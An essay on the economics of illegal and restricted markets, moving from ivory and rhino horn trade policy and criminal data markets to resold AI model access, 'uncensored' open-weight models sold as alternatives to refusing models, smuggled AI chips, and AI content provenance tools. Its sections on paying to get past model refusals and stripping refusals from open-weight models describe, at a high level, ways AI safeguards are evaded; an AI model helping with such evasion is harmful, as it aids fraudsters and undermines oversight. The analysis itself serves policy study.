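After the 1989 ban on international trade in ivory, CITES approved a sale of stockpiled tusks to Japan in 1999. Nobody had good records of poaching from before that sale, so nobody could measure its effect. CITES then set up a programme called MIKE (Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants). Its field staff look for carcasses at 79 sites in Africa and Asia and judge which animals were killed by poachers.

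In July 2008, CITES let China join Japan in a second ivory sale. That autumn, China bought 62 tons and Japan 45 tons from four southern African countries, which had collected the ivory from elephants that died naturally or that officials had killed to control the elephant population. A CITES committee had turned China down a year earlier on a six-to-six vote, so smugglers could hardly have predicted when approval would come. Hsiang and Sekar therefore reasoned that a sudden change in poaching in 2008 would be evidence that the sale caused it.

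They measured poaching as the share of dead elephants that poachers had killed, so that a more thorough search wouldn't be mistaken for an increase in killing. They had 562 annual figures from 77 sites between 2003 and 2013, and adjusted for each site's usual level. The average share was 34 per cent before 2008 and 50 per cent from then on, with most of the rise coming in a jump of 13 percentage points in 2008.

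The number of elephants poached rose by more than poaching's share of deaths did. An average site recorded about 13.6 deaths from other causes in 2007, so a poaching share of 34 per cent implies 7 poached elephants. In 2008 it recorded 13.1 deaths from other causes, so a share of 47 per cent implies 11.6 poached elephants, or 66 per cent more. Hsiang and Sekar also estimated that ivory smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 per cent.

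### The dispute over the jump

Scientists who advise CITES on elephant monitoring rejected this result in *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (CITES, 2016). In the monitoring programme's own analysis, poaching rose steadily from 2006 to 2011, apart from a dip in 2009, and did not jump in 2008. The advisers attributed the difference to Hsiang and Sekar's decision to give every site equal weight, regardless of how many carcasses its staff had found.

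In *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, Do, Levchenko and Ma found the jump only at sites with few carcasses. At 24 of the 77 sites, staff found fewer than three a year on average, while seven large sites accounted for more than half of poached elephants. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one can double the share counted as poached from one-third to two-thirds. Reclassifying seven carcasses from the smallest sites in 2008 made the jump statistically insignificant. Do and colleagues suggest that a large European grant for the programme may have paid for training that led rangers to classify more deaths as poaching.

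Hsiang and Sekar's *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016) answers the CITES advisers. Weighting each site by the number of carcasses its staff found that year gives it more weight in years of heavy poaching, so Hsiang and Sekar gave each site a fixed weight based on its average number of carcasses. The jump was then 12.8 points, almost the same as the 12.9 in their original estimate. McKenzie's *Weekly links September 30* quotes their separate answer to Do and colleagues, whom they accused of coding and statistical errors. They wrote that the jump also appeared at large sites after they corrected these errors. Do and colleagues then published a further reply.

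The fixed weights are a good answer to the objection that small, erratic sites produced the whole result. They still don't show how many more elephants died across Africa and Asia. Estimating that would require knowing how many elephants live around each site and how many carcasses the staff miss.

The CITES advisers also named other possible causes, including the global financial crisis, cheaper shipping, demand for gold and luxury watches, and a nine-year moratorium on further ivory sales. Hsiang and Sekar replied that shipping costs were unusually high in 2008 and fell only later, and that CITES had agreed the moratorium in 2007. Chinese sales of gold, diamonds and jewellery did not jump suddenly, and the available figures showed no such jump in rhino, tiger or leopard poaching in 2008. They did not separately test the effect of the financial crisis in their reply.

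Ivory prices are harder to reconcile with the jump. Do and colleagues examined 4,873 raw ivory prices and found no marked change in 2008 in either Africa or China. Hsiang and Sekar's model allows for steady prices, because extra demand pushes the price up while cheaper smuggling pushes it down. This is a reasonable explanation for China but a weaker one for Africa, where poachers would have little reason to kill many more elephants unless buyers paid them more or poaching itself became easier.

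There is also evidence against the idea that the sale made ivory respectable. *Study finds public opinion on ivory in China shifts over two decades* (McAlpine, 2023) describes an analysis of 6,394 Chinese news items. Coverage became more hostile to ivory after the 2008 sale and more favourable after the government announced its own ban in 2016. But newspapers may have written more about smuggling because there was more of it, and their tone may not match the tastes of people who buy ivory.

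The main economic argument for the sale was that it would reduce poaching, and none of these analyses found that it did. Whether it made poaching worse is unsettled. The sale was a poor test of plentiful legal supply because both governments released the ivory slowly. In Hsiang and Sekar's model, a larger sale would not change the direction of the effect, but only because they assume that laundering and new demand grow in proportion to the sale. A sale large enough to satisfy most buyers might have a different effect.

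### Mammoth tusks

A substitute can lower the premium while the restricted good stays illegal. It has to be cheap and similar enough to the original that buyers accept it, and it should not increase demand for the original. It also helps if officials can tell the two apart, since otherwise smugglers can pass off the original as the substitute.

Mammoth ivory from the Russian Arctic meets some of these conditions. Farah and Boyce (2019), in *Elephants and mammoths*, argue that it contributed to the early success of the 1989 ivory ban. According to the paper, the price of elephant ivory would have doubled from $100 a kilogram without the 80 tonnes of mammoth ivory that Russia exported each year from 2010 to 2012. Inside Science reported on an earlier version of the work, according to which poachers killed 34,000 African elephants a year and might have killed 85,000 without the mammoth ivory.

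These figures compare the real market with a modelled one, so they depend on how readily buyers switch. The $100 starting price is puzzling, since poachers in Kenya received about $190 a kilogram in 2014. Mammoth ivory plausibly saves some elephants, but the claim that it saves 50,000 a year needs stronger evidence.

Substitutes are least useful against buyers who want a product because it is rare or wild. Midgette and Gore suggest that many of the remaining buyers of some illegal wildlife products are like this. The wealthier rhino horn users in Hanoi also seem to be, since they would pay far more for wild horn than for farmed.

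### Synthetic rhino horn

The Conversation's *The trouble with using synthetic rhino horn to stop poaching* dates public interest in artificial horn to 2012, when Rhinoceros Horn LLC failed to raise money for it. Pembient, an American biotech company, revived the idea in 2015. Its founder, Matthew Markus, told Inside Science that artificial horn indistinguishable from the real thing, at one-eighth of the usual price, would eventually wipe out the profits from poaching. In KUNC's *How one tech startup aims to disrupt the market* (2024), he said Pembient's horn was meant to "invade the illicit market and collapse it".

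How much extra supply lowers the price depends on the elasticity of demand. With 10 per cent more horn on the market, the price would fall by 17 per cent at an elasticity of −0.5 but by only 6 per cent at −1.5. The inelastic demand that lets sellers profit from a crackdown also exposes them to a larger fall in price when supply grows.

Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes (2021), in *Theoretical analysis of a simple permit system for selling synthetic wildlife goods*, modelled a worst case for laundering, in which officials cannot tell synthetic horn from wild and anyone who pays for a permit can sell either. They used rough figures for the Chinese market, with an elasticity of −0.5 and a synthetic supply of up to 1,000 kilograms.

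| Cost of a permit per kg | Price of horn per kg | Horn poached |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic horn on sale | $26,000 | More than 3,200 kg |
| $6,000 | $18,018 | 2,089 kg |
| $9,000 | $20,395 | 1,904 kg |
| $10,000 or more | $21,944 | 2,249 kg |

Poaching falls in every case. Making permits more expensive helps until they cost $10,000, when poachers find it cheaper to sell illegally. They then have to kill more rhinos to replace the horn that the police seize.

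Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes stress that these numbers are only illustrative. They took their elasticity from earlier studies of rhino horn, whereas the Hanoi experiment gave −1.5, which may overstate how elastic demand is. If demand is elastic, the price would fall less, and easier laundering could lead to more poaching. The price would also fall less if horn lost its stigma, or if a single manufacturer held back supply to keep its profits up.

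### Why a maker would rather use a label

Chen had earlier proposed a different approach in HuffPost's *Fake It 'Til the Rhinos Make It?*, where he argued that the lemons problem, which economists usually regret, could save rhinos. His ideal fake would be hard to tell from wild horn but unpleasant or useless in some way that buyers care about.

Suppose buyers value wild horn at $60 a gram and the bad fake at $10, and poachers need $30 to cover their costs. If half the horn on sale is fake, buyers who cannot tell the difference will pay $35, and poaching is still profitable. If 60 per cent is fake, the price falls to $30 and poachers only break even. If the share of fakes rises further, poachers lose money on every gram and leave the market.

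A profit-seeking company has little reason to make such a fake and good reason to make something better. If buyers would pay $80 a gram for clean laboratory horn, the company would earn the full $80 by labelling it, but only $70 by selling it unlabelled in an even mixture with wild horn. Chen (2017) concluded in *The Economics of Synthetic Rhino Horns* that makers gain more by promoting their horn as superior to wild horn, and that this could raise prices and encourage poaching. The advertising might, for example, persuade new customers that rhino horn of any kind is worth having.

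Pembient planned to sell under a legitimate label, and Markus assumed that dealers in wild horn would sometimes pass the company's product off as real. Chen told Wake Forest University, where he teaches, that leaving synthetic horn to profit-seeking companies "probably isn't going to solve the poaching problem". A conservation group or government might therefore have to pay for the bad fakes.

### Conservationists' objections and the evidence so far

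Many conservationists oppose synthetic horn of any quality. The economist Blattman quotes their argument that it would reinforce belief in horn's supposed medical value and increase demand for "the real thing". He replies that cheaper horn would increase total consumption but should drive out high-cost suppliers such as poachers. Inside Science reported that the Center for Biological Diversity and WildAid asked the American government in 2016 to ban exports of synthetic horn.

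The 2019 New York Times article *Scientists Created Fake Rhino Horn. But Should We Use It?* adds the practical objection that police with few resources would have to work out which horn was real. Peter Knights, then head of WildAid, said in the article that fakes such as water buffalo horn already made up to 90 per cent of what was sold as rhino horn in Vietnam, and that "this experiment is already running". Chen replied that there is more than one way to flood a market.

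Knights's figure is a serious problem for the lemons argument. If nine pieces in ten were fake, the price in the earlier example would be $15, half of what poachers need, yet people still buy and sell wild horn. He may have overstated the share, but more likely, buyers who spend a lot can find real horn, for example through a dealer they know. Fakes would then mostly cheat poorer or less experienced customers and leave the trade that kills rhinos largely intact.

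No one has yet market-tested a fake good enough to fool experienced buyers. Researchers made one promising material from horsehair in 2019. In RSN's *Fake Rhino Horns Were Supposed to Foil Poachers. What Went Wrong?*, one of them, Fritz Vollrath of Oxford, leaves it to others to develop the technology "with the aim to confuse the trade". Wake Forest University's *Could lab-grown rhino horns stop poaching?* (2024) notes that despite years of debate, there is little research on the effects of engineered horn.

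### Spoiling trust between criminals

Trust matters at least as much to people who trade stolen card numbers, since a buyer sees only a string of digits. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants*, Franklin, Paxson and colleagues (2007) analysed seven months of messages from public chat channels where criminals traded such data. Channel administrators gave "verified" status to traders they considered honest.

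Franklin and colleagues proposed two ways to ruin this system. Investigators could create many false identities, earn them verified status, and then take orders without delivering. They could also accuse honest traders of cheating until those traders lost their status. Buyers would then trust every seller less and offer lower prices, as in the lemons example.

Herley and Florêncio (2010), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, argued that cheats, known as rippers, had already spoiled these channels without investigators' help. Sellers were offering stolen bank details for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. Other researchers had taken the many offers as evidence of a large and sophisticated trade. Herley and Florêncio asked why anyone would sell so cheaply something they could use themselves. They concluded that the details were easy to steal but hard to turn into cash,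 and that rippers in effect taxed every deal.

More fakes would mainly hurt newcomers who buy from strangers, and would give organised gangs a greater advantage because their members already trust one another. The rhino horn trade is similar if serious buyers there rely on dealers they know.

### How escrow and reviews restore trust

Illegal markets can also make trade between strangers safer. Under *escrow*, the website that runs the market holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, so a ripper who never sends them isn't paid. The website's staff settle disputes. Exploit brokers protect themselves in a similar way by paying in instalments, as Operation Zero did with Williams.

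Reviews discourage cheating by giving sellers something to lose. A seller who fills 50 orders a month at $100 each and makes $20 on each order earns a monthly profit of $1,000. Taking a month's payments and sending nothing would bring in $5,000, but bad reviews would then end the business. Cheating pays only if the seller already expects to stop trading within five months.

Silk Road, an early online drug market, used both escrow and reviews. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2013) found that about 98 per cent of buyers' feedback on the site was positive. Some of those reviews may have been false, but buyers probably wouldn't keep returning to a site where half the sellers cheated them.

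These systems make the attack that Franklin and colleagues proposed much more expensive, because investigators would have to deliver real drugs or working card numbers to earn good reviews. But escrow requires everyone to trust whoever runs the website. In 2015, the administrators of a market called Evolution disappeared with their customers' money. Taking over one trusted market may also do more damage than posting thousands of fake offers. In 2017, Dutch police secretly ran a market called Hansa for about a month and collected information on its users, while traders from the newly closed AlphaBay moved there.

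### Who bears the cost of the fakes

Fake rhino horn made from horsehair cheats the buyer but need not injure anyone, whereas many other fakes do cause injury. *Perfecting Criminal Markets* argues that punishing sellers of fake cocaine improves the market for real cocaine, which implies that tolerating those sellers should weaken it. But people swallow or inject fake drugs, and a counterfeit pill that contains fentanyl can kill them.

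Fakes can also hurt people who take no part in the trade. Flooding the market for stolen emails with forgeries would make genuine ones harder to sell, but each forgery could damage the reputation of its supposed author. Publishing old email keys avoids much of this harm because it casts doubt on stolen messages without anyone forging one. Doubt offers much less protection for intimate images, because a synthetic picture can humiliate the person it shows even when every viewer knows it is fake.

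## Restricted AI models and the markets for access to them

AI companies limit who can use their models and what for. Public models refuse some requests, such as those for help breaking into a company's network. Companies also block whole countries. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not let customers in China, Russia or Iran connect to its models directly. Some abilities are open only to people the company has vetted. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. A company can also keep a model or a discovery to itself.

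People pay to get around these limits for different reasons. A student in Shanghai may only want the homework help that a student in Chicago can buy legally. A fraudster in Chicago can buy ordinary access but wants answers the model refuses to give, or an account that nobody can trace.

Suppose a reseller charges 1,000 customers $20 a month, and 980 of them are students and 20 are fraudsters. Only $400 of its $20,000 monthly revenue comes from the fraudsters. Ending the country block would eliminate nearly all of this trade but prevent almost no fraud, so the size of such a market is a poor measure of the harm it does.

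### Resold access

Unofficial resellers offer access to well-known models through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Zhang and colleagues call these services "shadow APIs". They found 17 by searching the published code behind research papers, and counted 187 papers that had used one. Most of these papers' authors worked in places where companies restrict access, such as China. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services later closed.

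Between September and December 2025, the researchers bought access to eight models from each of three resellers and compared them with the official versions. They sent each model a fixed set of questions and checked which known model's answers the replies most resembled. Of the 24 models, 11 did not match the names they were sold under. In a trial on models of known identity, the test wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest sellers. At that rate, false positives would explain fewer than one of the 11 mismatches.

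Some of these mismatches look like cheating. Two resellers offered GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, but supplied something that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. One of them charged the full official price. But in four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, which cheating is unlikely to explain. The test may confuse closely related models, or resellers may send requests to whichever model they have available. The share of customers who got a worse model was therefore probably lower than 11 in 24.

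Resellers can also supply the correct model but with worse performance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, but answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent when bought from Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. At Google's price per question, a reseller's customer would have paid about 2.3 times as much for each correct answer as someone buying from Google.

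Evidence is mixed on whether resellers charge more than the official price, as one would expect if country blocks made access scarce. Zhang and colleagues give examples at 1.00, 1.09 and more than 7 times the official price, while other sellers advertise discounts. A seller using a stolen account pays nothing for the service and can undercut the company that runs it. Resellers may also take some of the premium by lowering quality instead of raising the price, as dealers do when they dilute fentanyl and charge the same for a bag.

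Zhang and colleagues found no link between a reseller's price and the accuracy its customers lost, and concluded that paying more offers no protection. That conclusion is too strong for a comparison of 24 products. Within the margin of error, each additional multiple of the official price could reduce the loss by nearly six percentage points or increase it by nearly three. Still, buyers who cannot check quality face the lemons problem. Several sellers have responded by using badges to say that their models have passed verification, and independent websites offer to test the models.

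Free access limits what resellers can charge. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 513 open-source projects that let other programs use the free access companies offer through their websites and apps. The projects drew on 64 services. Of the 62 whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

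People created 93 per cent of these projects in 2026. This suggests rapid growth, though the count omits older projects that their owners had deleted. A reseller will struggle to charge much for a model that customers can reach through free software, at least until the company blocks that access.

### Paying for what public models refuse

Criminals also sell AI services that promise to answer anything. Lin and colleagues' *Malla* (2024), an early study of this trade, examined 212 such services. Since then, *open-weight models* have become common as free substitutes. These are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so users can alter them to remove refusals.

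*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of these "uncensored" models. It also found 32 listings about them on three underground forums. Some of the listings explained how to build an alternative to paid criminal services such as WormGPT and FraudGPT.

People who can get similar answers for free have little reason to keep paying for a subscription, so refusals in public models probably create only a small premium for ordinary forbidden text, such as a scam email. The counts cannot confirm this, because many of the 11,598 models may be near-copies of one another, and a criminal without technical skills might still pay for something that works immediately. A larger premium is more likely for abilities that no free model has.

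### Smuggled chips

Prices for the chips that AI models run on are much better documented than prices for access to restricted models. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to a weaker chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Smugglers sell Nvidia's best chips in China in servers that each hold eight.

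| Date | Chip | Price of a server in China | Multiple of the American price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | B200 | Over 4 million yuan | – |
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan | About 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About 4 million yuan | About 1.15 |
| April 2026 | B300 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About 1.8 |
| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan | – |
| 9 November 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | – |
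| 26 November 2026 | B300 | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |

As supply grew, the price at first fell by between an eighth and a quarter, even though the new restriction was in force. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) cites the Financial Times's finding that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of chips in three months. According to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, one distributor obtained at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each. PC Gamer gives the July price as $489,000, about 50 per cent more than similar products cost in the United States.

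By late 2025, the premium on the newer B300 was only about $70,000 on a $500,000 server. In March 2026, American prosecutors went after the supply, charging a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips. By April the premium had risen to about $450,000, and industry sources told Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, that the crackdown had dried up the black market.

The crackdown was one of several causes. Three Chinese AI developers each reported that use of their models had grown six- or sevenfold since December, and a dispute between the two governments was holding up legal shipments of another Nvidia chip. The price of a B300 server in the United States had also risen by 10 per cent.

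The price formula from the section on drugs gives a rough breakdown of the April premium. If lost shipments had been smugglers' only extra cost, they would have had to lose 45 per cent of their servers to raise the price of each from $550,000 to $1 million. That loss rate seems too high to be the main explanation. The rest of the premium must have paid for the risk of prison, paid middlemen, or gone to sellers who happened to hold servers when supplies ran short. Sellers inside China carry little of the legal risk, because selling these chips is not illegal there, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. The people who divert the chips abroad face prosecution.

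Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, and in November the pressure on smuggling extended to these rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a new requirement that 51 per cent of an overseas partner's business be non-Chinese, and puts the black-market price of a B300 server at $2.8 million. On 16 November the American government announced its own limits on remote access. Ten days later, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported B300 server prices of up to $3.4 million.

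Outside China, the government's rule had the opposite effect, and rental prices dipped. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s, many meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Asian data centres also tried to rent their spare capacity to Americans. A worldwide shortage would have raised prices both inside and outside China, so the widening price gap is good evidence of a scarcity premium.

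The rule can explain only a small part of the premium, though, since the price had already reached $2.8 million a week before the announcement. The November figures are also offer prices, and $3.4 million was the highest, so servers may be selling for much less.

The shortage also raised prices for less powerful hardware. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 chip tripled in price to as much as $82,000. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports that a workstation card popular with start-ups rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 during 2026. Some companies looked into renting a B300 server instead, at up to 190,000 yuan a month, a rate at which three years' rent would have covered the April purchase price. Semafor reports that large Chinese technology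 companies were also rushing to buy chips from Huawei, a domestic supplier that American rules cannot cut off so easily.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had delivered computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About three-quarters of this computing power arrived in 2025.

The estimate averages the results of two methods. The first starts with alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which total almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It discounts that total for false or failed cases, then scales it up on the assumption that perhaps a quarter of smuggling is detected. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The results, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but the detection rate is an educated guess based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

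Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description globally, since Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3 per cent of the world's AI total. However, the same estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

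These quantities are known only up to the end of 2025, just before the steepest price increases, so nobody can yet tell whether smugglers are earning more. A server now costs six times what it did in late 2025, so total spending would drop only if the number sold fell by more than 83 per cent. The United States is trying to limit China's computing power, so the crackdown could succeed even if the remaining smugglers grow rich, unless they use the money to build better routes.

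### How long a withheld ability stays scarce

A restricted model keeps its premium only until people can get something as good elsewhere. The most a buyer should pay for early access is

(R − S) × T

where R is what the restricted model is worth to the buyer each month, S is what the best unrestricted model is worth after the cost of running it, and T is the number of months until an unrestricted model catches up.

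Suppose R is $10,000 and S is $6,000. If an open-weight model will catch up in six months, the buyer should pay at most $24,000. If it will take two years, the limit is $96,000.

The best open-weight models currently trail the strongest closed ones by months, and they are already good enough for many tasks. Suppose a closed model completes 80 per cent of a set of coding tasks, while an open-weight model completes 60 per cent at a tenth of the cost per attempt. Each success costs about 13 per cent as much with the open-weight model. A buyer who can tell when an attempt has failed therefore has little reason to pay for the closed model, except for tasks that only the closed model can do.

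Ordinary coding is an imperfect guide to the abilities that companies withhold. Unreleased models may lead public ones by more in hacking than in coding, and that lead may be large. The formula also understates the value of having an ability first. A criminal who can find flaws in bank software before the banks can may do most of the damage within a week. Six months later, the same ability may be nearly worthless because the banks have used it to repair their systems.

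Chip restrictions can weaken this limit on the premium, because an open-weight model is free to download but costs money to run. If scarce hardware adds $3,000 a month to the cost of running the substitute, S falls from $6,000 to $3,000, and the most the buyer would pay for six months of early access rises from $24,000 to $42,000. Residents of a country that is short of chips therefore have more reason to pay for resold access to foreign models.

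### Rewards and announcements

AI companies can pay outsiders to report ways past a model's safeguards, much as software companies pay bug bounties. A published reward may reveal a price that was previously hard to find and, like a bug bounty, set a minimum for what criminal buyers have to offer.

Suppose the reward is $20,000. If somebody claims it on the first day, such failures are probably cheap to find. If nobody claims it for six months, finding one may cost more than $20,000, or another buyer may be paying more.

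Rewards for reporting safeguard failures should usually affect criminal prices less than rewards for reporting phone exploits do. The reward reflects the harm a failure could do to the company, including embarrassment, and a fraudster with a free uncensored model has no reason to match it. Reporting also lets the company repair the failure, which makes it useless to anyone who has already bought it. The danger is greatest when the safeguards restrict an ability that no open-weight model has, because buyers then have no alternative.

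Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release could also raise its value, since people tend to take secrecy as a sign of quality. OpenAI gave outsiders more specific information than secrecy alone when it said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors had reason to take an interest. Spy agencies can also use such announcements to decide which company to break into. However, no documented sale or theft shows that such an announcement has raised anyone's offer, and companies that run vulnerable systems need the warning.

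### Cryptographic findings with no price

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they were restricting access to discoveries rather than to a model. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government about the weaknesses, which they described as no immediate threat to the public, but did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

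Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Nobody has reported an offer or a sale for the December findings, but they could be very valuable to an intelligence agency. A phone exploit stops working when the manufacturer fixes the flaw, whereas replacing a cryptographic method means changing software across the internet. If the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who recorded messages before the replacement might still be able to read them afterward.

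The announcement may also have made it more attractive to search for the same weaknesses. Withholding the methods makes the search harder, but rivals now know that there is something to find. Suppose a search costs $2 million and a working attack would be worth $10 million. A laboratory that estimates a 10 per cent chance of success expects a return of only $1 million, so it does not try. If the announcement raises its estimate to 50 per cent, the expected return is $5 million, and the search becomes worthwhile.

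The announcement, though, gives organisations more reason to hurry their move to newer cryptography without the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their moves to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. As others follow, a buyer will have fewer systems to attack and less reason to pay for the secret.

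## AI content labels, signatures and detectors

AI generators have made it easy to fake a photograph or a video, and companies and governments have responded with signed records, watermarks and detectors. These tools help people avoid being fooled, but they could also convince strangers that a stolen photograph is real, as DKIM does for stolen emails.

### What each tool establishes

*Content Credentials* are signed records attached to a picture, video or other file. The standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or editing program records what it did to the file and signs the record. Anyone can then check which device or program signed it and whether the protected parts have changed since.

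*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows which key signed a record and that nobody has altered the record since. It does not show that the record is true. A signature on a photograph of a staged scene is as valid as one on a photograph of a real event.

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that an AI generator adds to its output so that software can recognise it later. Many generators add no watermark, so a picture without one may still be synthetic. *Detectors* look for statistical traces of synthesis in the file. They work without the maker's cooperation, but they only estimate whether the picture is synthetic. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a detector usually cannot show who made a picture or whether the people in it gave permission.

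None of these tools shows whether a picture is harmless. A fake can humiliate someone even if it is correctly labelled, and people can add a false caption to a correctly signed photograph.

Adoption of Content Credentials is patchy. According to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*, Leica sold the first camera with them in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phone adds them to the photographs it takes. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds them mainly to pictures that AI has made or edited. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that Canon launched a system for news organisations in May 2026 and that Sony opened its own to individual photographers on 2 December. Most cheaper cameras do not sign pictures, and many social media platforms strip the credentials from uploaded files.

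Article 50 of the EU AI Act imposes two labelling duties, described in Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Companies that provide generators must mark the output so that software can detect it, and those who use generators must tell viewers when they are looking at a deepfake. The duties began on 2 August 2026, although Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. A voluntary code, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), sets out steps for complying.

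The United States has no federal law specifically on AI content in political campaigns. By April 2026, 29 states had passed laws on political deepfakes, but federal judges had struck down two of California's.

### How often detectors are wrong

Detectors do much better on familiar kinds of picture than on unfamiliar ones. Jia and colleagues list published results for CoDA, a 2026 detector with some of the best scores. It correctly classified 96 to 98 per cent of pictures in three standard test sets, but its accuracy fell to 91 per cent on pictures from unfamiliar generators and 78 per cent on unfamiliar subject matter. DRCT, a 2024 detector, scored 90 per cent overall on another test set but only 64 per cent on re-digitized pictures, such as photographs of a screen.

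Even an accurate detector gives many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time and 20 pictures in every 1,000 are fake. It will catch 18 of the fakes but also flag 98 genuine pictures, so about 84 per cent of the pictures it flags will be genuine.

Someone selling stolen pictures could benefit from the same detector. In the earlier example, three files in ten were genuine, so an unproven file sold for $30. If buyers check 100 files with the detector, 27 of the 30 genuine ones pass, along with 7 of the 70 fakes. About 79 per cent of the files that pass are genuine, so buyers would pay up to $79 for one. If the detector were right only 64 per cent of the time, they would pay about $43.

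This advantage disappears if forgers can use the detector too. They can keep making fakes until 70 pass, and then only 28 per cent of passing files are genuine. A detector therefore adds most to the value of stolen pictures when buyers trust it and forgers cannot use it, which is also when it is most useful to a newspaper.

### What a missing signature comes to mean

If most genuine pictures carry signatures, people will have more reason to doubt unsigned ones. Suppose 70 of every 100 pictures are genuine, and fakes never carry a valid signature. The table compares a world like today's with one in which nearly every genuine picture is signed.

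| | Signing is rare | Signing is nearly universal |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pictures that cameras sign | 35 | 70 |
| Those whose signature survives online | 7 | 63 |
| Genuine share of pictures without a signature | 68% | 19% |
| Value of proof, if a proven picture is worth $100 | $32 | $81 |

The last row uses the 100(1 − q) formula from the section on stolen emails, where q is the genuine share of unproven files. Both columns have the same number of fakes, but proof is worth far more in the second because so few of its unproven pictures are genuine.

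Adam Rose, writing for Poynter (2026), looks forward to a time when audiences will treat a missing record as a reason to be sceptical. C2PA is more worried about this than its supporters often are. Its harm assessment (C2PA, 2024) gives two dangers a "high" rating for severity, scale and likelihood. People may discredit legitimate pictures because they lack credentials, and the public may trust large publishers and doubt smaller ones that cannot afford the tools.

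Rose and C2PA are both right about what would happen. The extra scepticism would help somebody smeared with an unsigned fake, but it would hurt a witness who films a police beating on an old phone.

Experiments suggest that people also misread the provenance records that do reach them. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how 595 people in the United States and Britain judged social media posts with provenance information. The information often made participants more doubtful of deceptive pictures, as intended. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, it also led some to disbelieve honest pictures. Such records are likely to be common while platforms keep stripping or damaging provenance information.

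Labels for AI content can also make people doubt things that are true. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. This effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false.

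### The liar's dividend

Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a person gets from calling genuine evidence fake once convincing fakes are common. Fstoppers reports that lawyers in litigation involving Tesla and Elon Musk argued that courts should exclude videos of past statements because the videos might be deepfakes. Defendants accused of storming the US Capitol in January 2021 suggested that footage of themselves might be deepfaked too.

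People often doubt images and videos without anyone involved in the case having to claim that they are fake. Days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, a genuine video of an earlier encounter between Pretti and federal officers appeared online, and many commenters insisted that it was AI-generated. When President Trump posted a photograph of the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, journalists hesitated to accept it, and The New York Times found detectors of little help.

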